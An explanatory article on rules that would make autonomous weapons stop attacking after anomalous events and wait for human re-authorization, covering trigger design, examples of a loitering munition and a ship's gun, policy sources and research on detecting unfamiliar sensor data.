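# Requiring Human Re-authorization of Autonomous Weapons After Anomalous Events

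## What a halt and re-authorization rule asks of a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the usual definition covers missile interceptors and even landmines, which armed forces have had for decades. Under a proposed halt and re-authorization rule, an autonomous weapon loses permission to attack if it encounters conditions its commander did not clear it for, and only a new decision by a person can restore that permission.

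### From search to attack

Attacking a target involves the same sequence of tasks, which military writers call the kill chain, whether people or software do them. Sensors such as radars, cameras, or receivers tuned to enemy transmissions scan an area. When something in the data stands out, a soldier or a program compares it with a description of what the weapon is meant to hit. If the match is good enough, the soldier or program "selects" that object as the target. The weapon then "engages" the target, which means tracking it and firing at it or flying into it.

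People still write the target criteria for an autonomous weapon, but, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, they do not choose the specific objects it will hit. They control the weapon mostly through the approved envelope, which is the set of times, places, targets and conditions for which a commander has cleared it to act.

US policy, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them, contrary to some news reports. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One example is the HARM, an American missile that homes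 in on radar transmissions. It flies for about four and a half minutes and its seeker covers a narrow field, so it is of little use unless the crew launches it at a known or likely radar.

The Israeli Harpy also attacks radars but counts as autonomous. It can fly for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area, and it dives into a radar when it finds one. Its crew needs only a general idea of where radars might be.

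An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also picks its own targets, but its operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive classes it as a kind of autonomous weapon because it can fire without waiting for approval. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, has such a mode, and Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* counted at least 30 countries with such defences.

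A weapon's hardware alone does not determine whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, so in practice the Altius is semi-autonomous. A halt rule depends on this separation between what a weapon can do and what it is permitted to do, because a military can change the permission in software or in orders without altering the sensors or the warhead.

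### The rule, step by step

The rule runs as a sequence:

1. Trigger: a condition that someone stated beforehand comes true, and takes away the weapon's permission to engage.
2. Halt: the weapon can no longer attack, though it may go on moving and sensing.
3. Fallback state: the weapon does whatever its designers and commander chose for the wait, such as circling or flying home.
4. Request: the weapon sends a person the reason for the halt and the information needed to judge it.
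5. Human decision: the person approves, refuses, or fails to answer in time.
6. Restored or refused permission: an approval is the re-authorization, and the weapon may engage again. After a refusal or silence the halt stands.

In engineering terms, a halt and re-authorization rule moves the weapon between permission states. A permission state is the set of actions the weapon's software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. The Pentagon's directive similarly requires a weapon that cannot keep to its operators' intentions to end the engagement or obtain further operator input.

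Two invented weapons show how differently the sequence can go. All their numbers are assumptions, picked for easy arithmetic.

One example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a single warhead that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Its commander has cleared it to attack armoured vehicles inside a box 5 km on a side for 30 minutes. It has a radio link to an operator and flies at an assumed 100 km/h, so it can cross the box in three minutes. Suppose that twelve minutes into the flight, its satellite positioning starts to give a different location from its other navigation sensors, which the commander listed as a trigger. The munition may no longer be inside the box. It halts any attack, climbs, circles, and sends the operator its latest images and the two conflicting positions. The operator has up to 18 minutes of the original clearance left to work out where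 it is. If no reply comes, the likely loss is a chance to destroy one tank.

The other weapon is a ship's gun that fires a stream of shells at an anti-ship missile in the last seconds of its flight. Assume the missile travels at 300 metres a second and the gun's radar detects it 9 km out, 30 seconds before impact. Assume too that the gun can hit the missile once it is within 1.5 km, but that wreckage from a hit inside 600 metres would still strike the ship. The gun then has three seconds of useful fire, starting 25 seconds after detection. If the radar return matches no known missile and that mismatch triggers a halt, the steps are the same as for the munition. But a sailor has only seconds to decide, and the ship may be lost if nobody lifts the halt. If the object is a friendly aircraft, firing without a halt kills the people in it.

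### Other ways of keeping a human involved

What separates this rule from its neighbours is mostly what happens when no human does anything.

| Arrangement | What stops an attack | If no human acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every shot | The weapon waits each time | No attack takes place |
| Supervisor's veto | The supervisor steps in | The attack goes ahead |
| Off switch | Someone notices a fault and shuts the weapon down | The weapon carries on |
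| Halt and re-authorization | A trigger | Attacks go ahead until a trigger, then cease |

C-RAM, the American gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds, requires a person to approve every shot. Software finds and tracks the incoming round and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and presses a button. Under a halt rule, most attacks would not need individual approval.

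US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to a Congressional Research Service note (2026), a person can supply that judgment by assessing the operational environment and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. All the human judgment can therefore happen before launch. In a hard case described in Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers a search for individual tanks. A halt rule would return that question to a person when it arises, but only if someone had already listed the formation breaking up as a trigger.

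A supervisor's veto works only if the supervisor is willing to use it. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp want states to build command pathways into autonomous weapons so that a person can re-enter the decision. They also expect people to hesitate before overruling a machine that usually performs better than they do, and to hesitate more as it improves. An automatic trigger stops the weapon without anyone having to overcome that reluctance. But at the fifth step, the same deference can make people ready to approve whatever the machine was about to do.

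An off switch provides no way to resume the mission, and someone must notice a problem before using it. Defense One adds that a software kill switch works only while the communications link holds and the system still responds to commands. A halt built into the weapon doesn't depend on the link, but it still depends on working software, so a fault or a hacker that disables the targeting checks could also disable the halt.

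### Scharre's argument about operational risk

Scharre gives the best-developed argument for having a human somewhere in the process, and it concerns safety more than law or ethics. He assumes that the weapon works properly and lawfully under most conditions, and considers how much harm it could do if it failed, before anyone corrected it. He calls this its damage potential. It increases with the weapon's destructive power, speed, ammunition and reach, the sensitivity of its surroundings, and the delay between the failure and the correction.

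Scharre isolates the effect of autonomy by comparing four weapons that could share the same radar-seeking sensor and the same flaw, a tendency to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM has only a few minutes and a narrow field of view in which to find a wrong target, and its crew can decide not to fire another. The Harpy has hours, which makes an error more likely, but it carries only one warhead. Other Harpies already in the air may be beyond recall. A reusable drone that waits for approval before each strike might fire one missile at a wrong target before its controllers noticed the flaw. Without the approval step, the same drone could keep striking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

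The longer a faulty weapon goes uncorrected, the more wrong targets it can attack. If it attacks *r* wrong targets a minute, correction takes *T* minutes, and it carries *m* shots, it will make about *r* × *T* wrong attacks, up to a maximum of *m*. A hypothetical drone with six missiles that makes two wrong attacks a minute would make about four if its supervisor needed two minutes to notice and intervene. Ten drones with the same fault would make about forty. Scharre thinks this multiplication matters because thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make the same mistake together, whereas copies of one program can. A trigger that halted the drones within ten seconds of the fault would limit each to about one wrong attack.

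That last figure assumes the trigger fires, and Scharre's reasoning only partly supports a halt rule on this point. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts react quickly on one another will sooner or later fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Putting a person between one engagement and the next slows those reactions somewhat. But a trigger responds only to conditions that its designers foresaw, at least in outline. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the computer rated the data as highly reliable. A trigger keyed to low confidence would not have fired. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, disbelieved the report because an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him. A broader trigger, such as "this attack resembles nothing in our plans",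 might have caught the error, but it would presumably also halt weapons on many days when nothing was wrong.

### Flash wars and circuit breakers

Delay becomes more dangerous when the other side has fast machines too. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. US regulators traced the fall to an automated sale, completed in 20 minutes instead of the usual hours, and to high-frequency trading programs that reacted to it. Other researchers dispute that account, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, but Scharre finds broad agreement that the algorithms at least made things worse. Defense One's article warned of a military equivalent, a "flash war", in which malfunctioning or interacting weapons escalate a crisis before commanders can follow events. The warning rests on analogy, as no flash war has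 been recorded. Rivals would have little chance of testing for this risk in advance, since neither will show the other its software.

Regulators responded to the crash with circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices drop too quickly, and Defense One's article proposed "human circuit breakers" for weapons. Scharre later used the same image for the C-RAM operator who approves each shot. The halt rule is more like the market version, because trading runs freely until it crosses a stated threshold. Scharre reports a handful of trading halts on an average day and more than 1,000 on a single day in August 2015, and small flash crashes have continued despite the circuit breakers.

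A stock exchange can stop every trader at once, but in war, as Scharre puts it, there is no arbiter to call "time out". If a ship's gun halts during a missile attack, the missile keeps coming. An enemy who works out what triggers a halt can also cause one on purpose, a version of what Scharre calls behavioural hacking, the exploitation of a system's predictable reactions. A one-sided halt still has some value because it stops one of the two machines from reacting to the other, and it is most valuable where holding fire carries little risk. Scharre worries in particular about armed autonomous drones on patrol in a period of tension, when a single unintended shot could start the fighting, and such drones can often wait for human re-authorization.

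### Earlier proposals

Parts of the halt and re-authorization rule appeared in a scheme in *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), by Nyagudi Musandu, an independent researcher in Nairobi. Each time the weapon senses a target, its software assembles a "codified key", a record with fields such as the time, the sensor readings, and whether the target is hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined. The key activates one of fourteen switching rules. One lets a pre-programmed attack proceed, and another forbids attack. Under a "not-forbidden" rule for cases in between, the software invites a human operator to execute the attack. If a key activates more than one rule, the command module cancels any action not yet carried out and waits for another key. Errors in the key's fields also block an attack.

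Musandu's scheme included a halt and a human operator, but it did not require the operator to re-authorize the weapon after a halt. When rules clash, the next key can let the weapon proceed with no person involved. An operator who receives an unclear case carries out that attack rather than handing permission back to the weapon. One of the fourteen rules lets the weapon start an attack on a target it has learned to classify as hostile. The scheme was a design on paper, with no source code or trial.

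Scharre's paper dealt with a narrower case, the loss of the radio link. A "fail-safe" vehicle would then strike only targets that humans had already authorized. A "fail-dangerous" one could also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one could attack new targets as it found them. The fail-deadly design is nearly the reverse of a halt rule. Wood's *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes similar real weapons, which gain autonomy when they lose contact with their operators, as a response to enemy jamming.

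Daniele Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, came at the matter through law. They propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part fixes one of five levels of control:

- L1: a human selects the target and starts the attack.
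- L2: a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects and a human must approve.
- L4: a program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can abort.
- L5: no human takes part after activation.

L1 and L2 are the default, and anything looser needs an internationally agreed exception. L5 is never acceptable.

These rules fix the level of control for a given use of a weapon. A halt rule would change that level during the mission, dropping the weapon from L4 or L5 to L3 once a trigger fires. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably not consider this enough for the loitering munition. They think loitering calls for more control, because the conditions that justified a launch can change while the weapon circles. Until a trigger fires, an unsupervised munition is still at L5. A defender of the rule could reply that the commander exercised control by setting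 the 5 km box and the 30-minute limit, and that the triggers enforce those limits. The Dutch government has similarly argued for control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that such control does little for targets of opportunity and is deeply problematic where civilians are present.

They are more lenient towards the ship's gun. They name Phalanx, an American gun of this type, among the defences that might run at L4, and concede that some defensive reactions may be too fast for a person to follow. For those reactions, they suggest alerting the operator to possible changes with a display that colours incoming objects by their resemblance to known projectiles.

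## Deciding which events should halt an engagement

Someone has to define "unexpected conditions" in terms of things the weapon can measure, with a threshold for each, because a computer cannot check for them directly. For example, "halt if navigation is unreliable" might become "halt if the satellite position and the position calculated from the motion sensors differ by more than 200 metres for two seconds".

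Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, suggests finding these conditions by listing what must currently be true for the weapon to take each of its actions (navigating, transmitting, tracking a target, attacking it). His candidates include healthy sensors, a confirmed target identity, fresh data, agreement between sensors, and a position inside the boundary and away from protected sites. When a condition stops being true, the weapon loses only the actions that require it, so a munition with a faulty targeting camera can still navigate.

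The table applies this to the loitering munition, which may attack armoured vehicles in a 5 km box for 30 minutes. All the thresholds are assumptions. "Measurement" means that two people with the same data would always agree on whether the trigger had fired.

| Family | Sample trigger for the munition | Measurement or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 29 minutes 50 seconds have passed, or the target is less than 250 m inside the edge of the box | Measurement |
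| Faults | The camera fails a self-test, or two calculations of position differ by more than 200 m for two seconds | Measurement |
| Communications | No valid message has come from the operator for 60 seconds | Measurement |
| Conflicting evidence | The camera and the heat sensor put the target in different classes | Measurement |
| Civilians, surrender, protected objects | A person on foot is within 50 m of the target, or the camera picks up a white flag or a red cross | Judgment, with measurable stand-ins |
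| Unfamiliar scene | The image scores as less familiar than 99 percent of test images | Measurement of the score, judgment of what it means |
| Failed prediction | The box holds more than twice as many vehicles as the mission plan forecast | Measurement, against a human forecast |
| Own-side behaviour | Another munition with the same software has attacked something it should not have | Judgment |

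### Clocks, boundaries and broken links

Limits on time and place are the easiest to write. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes fail-safe mechanisms, set by users before launch, that make a weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its boundaries. A boundary also needs a margin for error. Suppose the munition can misplace a target by 100 metres, its dive lasts ten seconds, and a tank drives at 50 km/h. The tank covers about 140 metres during the dive, so one that seems to be 240 metres inside the permitted box could be at the edge when the warhead arrives. Excluding targets in the outer 250 metres allows for both the location error and the tank's movement, but it reduces the usable area from 25 square kilometres to about 20.

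Commanders can also put places inside the box off limits. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a loitering weapon that recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Its operator could fly it only at night, when the buses are empty, and keep it 500 feet away from schools, where the buses park. These limits would give the weapon far less opportunity to kill children, though it would still misidentify buses at the same rate. The operator could set them only because testers had already found the problem.

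A lost radio link is easy to measure, but deciding whether it should halt the weapon is much harder. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) name unreliable or jammed links as one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy. An enemy who knew that a weapon halted without a link could protect its tanks by jamming the link continuously. Oktenli replies to this objection that keeping full permission on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would let a weapon continue attacking some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, and require outside confirmation for others.

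*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for writing legal limits into software, would instead let a machine that is out of contact keep its authority until it reaches the limits in its mission plan. If the munition lost its link at minute 12, it could go on attacking until minute 30, whereas the table's rule would halt it at minute 13. The longer period is easier to justify over an empty desert than over a town.

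Halting an engagement when evidence conflicts resembles an existing legal rule. As Trumbull explains, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks when there is "doubt" about whether a person or object is a lawful target. The protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so whoever writes the trigger has to decide which disagreements between sensors count as doubt. For example, a camera and a heat sensor might disagree about a tank simply because its engine has been off all night.

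### Civilians and surrender

Boulanin and colleagues explain why a technical description cannot determine who is protected. A weapon can match heat, weight, speed or shape, but legal protection depends on what people are doing and can change within moments, as when a soldier surrenders or a civilian joins the fighting. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study, quotes the philosopher Leonard Kahn's view that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant. Deveraux himself is more hopeful and thinks a machine could look for a weapon, an enemy uniform and a location in enemy-held territory. But a soldier about to surrender may have all three.

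A trigger's task is simpler than a targeting program's because it only has to detect that a judgment is needed. If someone is beside a tank, the munition only has to detect a person, and the operator can decide whether that person is a civilian. Van Diggelen and colleagues include a similar arrangement among their designs for human-machine teams, in which the software recognises a morally sensitive situation and leaves the decision to a human. Such triggers would cause many unnecessary halts. For example, tank crews climb out of their tanks, so a rule that halted an engagement whenever people were within 50 metres would stop many lawful attacks.

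Deciding whether to halt because of another friendly weapon's behaviour also requires judgment, since someone must first recognise that the weapon has gone wrong. If one munition dives at a tractor, every munition with the same software may share the flaw, which is a strong reason to halt them all. However, one mistaken report could then halt the whole group.

### The formation that scattered

Some triggers are events that contradict the commander's forecast. In a case described by Just Security, the commander expected a tank formation to still be together when a drone swarm arrived 20 minutes after the sighting, but the tanks had scattered. Whether the commander's approval still applies then depends on what the Pentagon means by a "specific target group". Its examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security infers that a class as broad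 as "any armored vehicle" may not qualify, but the Pentagon has not explained how cohesive a group must be. If the drones hunted the tanks one at a time and broke the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the strike was responsible.

To turn this into a trigger, the commander would have to define the formation in numbers. The order might describe ten tanks inside a circle 400 metres across and require a halt if the swarm finds fewer than seven together. Drones can measure that, but it would be much harder for them to tell whether a lone tank was one of the original ten. At 30 km/h a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so by then each of the ten could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which could also contain tanks that were never in the formation.

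It may not matter much which tank the drone hits, since tanks are military objects by nature, as Trumbull notes, and are unlikely to lose that status. But their surroundings may have changed. Trumbull contrasts a strike on a tank in an open field with a strike on one driving through a town, where the harm to civilians could be far greater. Tanks that have sought cover may well be among houses. Halting the attack when buildings or people are nearby would address that danger more directly than halting it when the formation breaks up. It would not show that the commander had approved an attack on that particular tank, and the law offers little help on this point. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) finds that lawyers still need to clarify what a "specific military objective" means for weapons that work from preprogrammed targets.

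The loitering munition avoids the problem because its commander cleared it to attack any armoured vehicle in the box. A broader clearance relies on fewer forecasts that could fail, so a commander can avoid halts by approving more at the start.

### Why "anything unfamiliar" is a poor trigger

A catch-all trigger for events that nobody foresaw could halt an engagement whenever the scene looks unfamiliar. Software can score how far an image lies from a recognition model's training images, but the score measures novelty rather than danger. The trigger could therefore halt an engagement because of fresh snow that affects nothing important, yet allow an attack on a tank parked in a hospital courtyard.

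The other difficulty is how often such a trigger would fire. War is full of smoke, wreckage and improvised camouflage, and the same strange conditions can affect many weapons at once. Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) described taxis freezing and causing traffic jams.

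An enemy could cause the same kind of surge by jamming satellite navigation across a region. Suppose an army has 40 loitering munitions in the air, each halts once every ten minutes, and an operator needs two minutes to deal with a halt. Four re-authorization requests would arrive every minute, enough to keep eight operators constantly busy.

Soldiers may resist this workload even when they favour human control. Van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers into a virtual-reality search-and-rescue mission with unarmed robots. Several said they valued control, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's activities. The researchers therefore added a limit on communication to their design requirements and suggested making more of the decisions before the mission. Eight people in a simulation are weak evidence about combat, where the pressure on operators would presumably be greater.

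### Forbidden conditions and permitted conditions

Without a good catch-all, designers still have to decide how the weapon responds to unlisted events. If they list only forbidden conditions, the weapon may attack under any other condition, whereas it halts if they list only permitted ones and none of them applies.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue for a list of forbidden conditions. Their weapon would abort an attack if it unexpectedly detected a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender. They contrast this with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software that would work out everything the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit. They think a short, fixed list leaves fewer chances for a fatal error because the machine has much less to interpret. An enemy might paint red crosses on its tanks,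 but Galliott and Scholz answer that this would be a war crime and that armed forces could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. A munition that can circle for 18 minutes would have some time for that check.

Deveraux also prefers prohibitions, for a different reason. The Pentagon could calm most international worries by allowing autonomous weapons to attack only easily recognised targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, but he thinks this would make the weapons much less useful. Explicitly forbidding certain actions leaves commanders room to assess each mission. His argument works better for orders to commanders than for instructions to weapons, because a commander can think about a situation that no rule covers, whereas a munition would just continue its attack.

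Engineers of self-driving cars usually take the opposite approach. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate safely, such as certain types of road, speeds and weather. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats it as a subset of all the surroundings a car might encounter, which engineers specify with statements about listed attributes. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) adds that the car should detect when it has left those conditions and reach a safe state. That paper's definition also includes how well the system performs, so a system that performed badly in ordinary weather would be outside its domain too.

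For the munition, the statements could include "visibility is at least 2 km" and "wind is below 40 km/h". Designers then don't have to predict what might make a statement false. A sandstorm, a burning oil depot or a smokescreen would halt the weapon if it reduced visibility below 2 km, even if the designers had never considered that cause.

The method still depends on a good choice of attributes. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) shows how engineers made that choice for a system that spots intruding drones. Experts supplied scenarios that specified the environment, moving objects such as drones and birds, fixed scenery such as the sun, and details such as the sun's position in the sky. The rule cannot respond to anything left off such a list. For example, a truce that began fifteen minutes into the munition's flight would not change the wind, the visibility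 or the tanks, so no trigger would fire and someone would have to call the weapon off.

Van Diggelen and colleagues extend the idea to a "moral operational design domain", the conditions in which a weapon's behaviour is morally acceptable. They say some weapons may have no such conditions. Their example of a weapon with a workable domain is Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by Thales that can fire autonomously. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

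The two kinds of list can be combined, so that the weapon may attack only if every permitted condition holds and no forbidden condition does. The main drawback is false alarms, meaning halts when nothing relevant was wrong. If each condition needlessly stops 2 percent of attacks, independently of the rest, then eight conditions will stop about 15 percent and twenty will stop about 33 percent. This seems acceptable for the loitering munition, since a needless halt usually means a delay or, at worst, a missed tank. The munition could therefore use both lists and halt when in doubt.

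The ship's gun has three seconds to fire. Its crew could check the permitted conditions, such as open water and a sector clear of friendly aircraft, before switching it to automatic. During an attack, only a few forbidden conditions, such as a friendly aircraft's identification signal, should be able to stop it. The gun would therefore fire in situations no one had foreseen, and the crew would accept that risk when they switched it to automatic.

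### Who sets the triggers, and who may change them

The knowledge needed to set a trigger comes from different people at different times. In Boulanin and colleagues' scheme, engineers limit the types of target and build in the fail-safe mechanisms, users set the area and duration before a mission, and operators supervise during it. Under this scheme, the munition's designer would set the 200-metre navigation threshold, because it depends on how the sensors behave, and the commander would set the box, the time limit and the forecast of vehicles. Deveraux proposes that the commander's staff work through a checklist that includes flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may go without human contact. He warns against reserving approval for the most senior officers, and suggests that brigades or even battalions could authorise the less controversial weapons.

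Lawyers could be involved at either stage. Oktenli wants legal reviewers to see the conditions for each action before the weapon enters service, and he does not expect commanders to manage every sensor threshold. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes involving a legal officer in each mission to review the plan, written as clauses that software then enforces. For some classes of attack, several designated officers would each hold a separate software lock, and the weapon could use force only if all the locks allowed it.

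Combat will create pressure to change the settings. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss an enemy who puts tyres on its tanks so that sensors no longer recognise the vehicles. Troops would want new software within hours. Under US Army policy, soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidate its legal approval, and a central office must review it again. McKee and Colclough propose letting unit lawyers do a first review, or letting a regional headquarters review changes to a system whose basic design has already passed review. They leave open when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics counts as a substantial change.

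Loosening the munition's triggers can expose more objects to attack. If a unit changed the settings to accept tanks with odd outlines, the munition might also accept a farm trailer piled with tyres. Setting a smaller area or a shorter time limit cannot add to what it may attack. An army could therefore let any operator tighten the munition's triggers but require a commander and a lawyer to approve any loosening. The ship's gun would need approval for changes in both directions, because a sailor who added a trigger might leave the ship undefended.

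## Detecting those events in time

A trigger helps only if the weapon's sensors and software register the condition before the attack. A few lines of code can detect an expired time limit, a crossed boundary or a lost radio link. Recognising an unfamiliar scene is much harder, and engineers have only partly solved the problem.

### Range checks and independent sensors

A range check compares a reading with fixed limits. The loitering munition's computer might check every second that the wind is below 40 km/h and the battery voltage is normal. Such checks are simple enough for engineers to verify completely. But a wrong reading can fall within the limits. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals, the munition's receiver may report a false position inside the 5 km box.

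Comparing independent sensors can expose an error of this kind. Suppose the error in the satellite position has a standard deviation of 30 metres, and the error in the position calculated from the motion sensors has one of 40 metres. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two positions has a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. The 200-metre trigger suggested earlier is four times that, and normally distributed errors would exceed it by chance about once in 16,000 readings. In practice the motion sensors' error grows during a flight, so a fixed threshold would cause more false alarms towards the end. The comparison also fails when one cause affects both sensors. For example, smoke may cause two cameras to give the same wrong answer.

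A range check can also cover some weaknesses of a recognition model. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained neural networks to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. Accuracy depended mostly on how steeply the radar pointed down. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in the training data, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. An aircraft knows its own viewing angle, so Shaya suggests passing the image to an analyst whenever that gap is large. The software doesn't have to judge the image for this check, but somebody has to know beforehand that the angle affects accuracy.

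### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike the data engineers used to train a recognition model. A detector for such inputs gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold. Designers usually run the detector on familiar test images and set the threshold so that 95 percent of them pass. The other 5 percent are false alarms. A more lenient threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, in which the weapon fails to halt when something relevant is wrong. No threshold avoids both errors unless the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap.

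The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A neural network produces a raw number *z*ₖ for each class *k*, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The score is the largest softmax share. If the raw numbers for tank, truck and tractor are 4, 1 and 0, the tank's share is 0.94. If they are 2, 1.5 and 0, its share is 0.57, which is below a threshold of 0.8 and would halt the attack. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score as a starting point and warned that softmax confidence is misleading on its own.

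Another score measures distance. Just before its final step, a network represents each image as a list of numbers called features. Engineers calculate the average features μₖ of each class, and a matrix *C* that records how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image with features φ is then:

*d* = minₖ (φ − μₖ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (φ − μₖ)

With a single feature, the score is the squared number of standard deviations between the image and the nearest class average. If tanks are the nearest class and average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image at 16 scores 9. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that this method works well for some networks and badly for others, partly because the overall size of the feature values varies greatly between images. Rescaling each image's features to the same overall size improved results across 44 image models. Their best detector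 still accepted 18.4 percent of unfamiliar photographs while accepting 95 percent of familiar ones.

A third approach trains several networks from different random starting points and looks for disagreement. If *M* networks give the shares *p*ₘ, and p̄ is their average, then:

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/*M*) Σₘ H(*p*ₘ)

H is entropy, which is high when the shares are spread evenly. Suppose two networks each give 50 percent to "tank" and 50 percent to "tractor". Their disagreement score is zero because their outputs match, even though both outputs mark the image as ambiguous. If one gives 99 percent to "tank" and the other gives 99 percent to "tractor", the score is 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the networks converge on the same answers as the training set grows, so their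 disagreement shrinks even for objects that none of them has seen.

### Results on aerial, infrared and radar images

Results on overhead images are worse than Müller and Hein's. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a network to classify scenery in one collection of aerial images and tested it on another, gathered independently. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent. They then tried six detectors that score images one at a time. These took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, which would be fast enough even for the ship's gun.

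The six detectors' accuracy would be a problem. They scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on AUROC, a standard measure of the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. At a true-positive rate of 95 percent, their false-positive rates were between 83 and 88 percent. Depending on which images count as "positive", the detectors either missed over four-fifths of the unfamiliar images while passing 95 percent of the familiar ones, or had to flag over four-fifths of the familiar images to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

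Statistical tests on batches of 16 to 64 images generally did better, and one worked well even with 16. But the reported times leave out the time needed to collect the batch. If the munition photographed a new scene every second, collecting 64 images would take about a minute, and it would fly almost 1.8 km in that time.

A flag may also have little to do with whether the model is wrong. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories trained networks on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles, with heavy artificial noise added. They flagged any image whose features lay far from those of its nearest training example. On simulated images without the noise, one network flagged 66 percent yet classified 98 percent correctly. On real radar images, it flagged only 30 percent and classified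 69 percent correctly.

The flags were still somewhat informative on those real images. The network correctly identified 52 percent of the flagged images and 76 percent of the others. By those figures, halting on every flag would have prevented fewer than half of the network's roughly 420 errors and would also have stopped about 210 correct identifications. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good proxy for whether a network can do its task.

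Sometimes the software never detects the object, so it has nothing to score. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, report that their best infrared system missed over 40 percent of drones. It did worst with very small drones, cluttered urban backgrounds, and drones at about the same temperature as their surroundings. If the munition's heat sensor similarly misses a person beside a tank, the re-authorization trigger for people near the target will not activate.

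Other failures are easy to notice. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) describes an infrared system that found 70 to 93 percent of targets in three standard datasets, but only 30 percent of the tiny ships in images taken from space. It also wrongly marked nearly 6 percent of all pixels in the space images as targets, compared with less than 0.02 percent in the standard datasets. A simple limit on the number of detections per image would catch this kind of failure.

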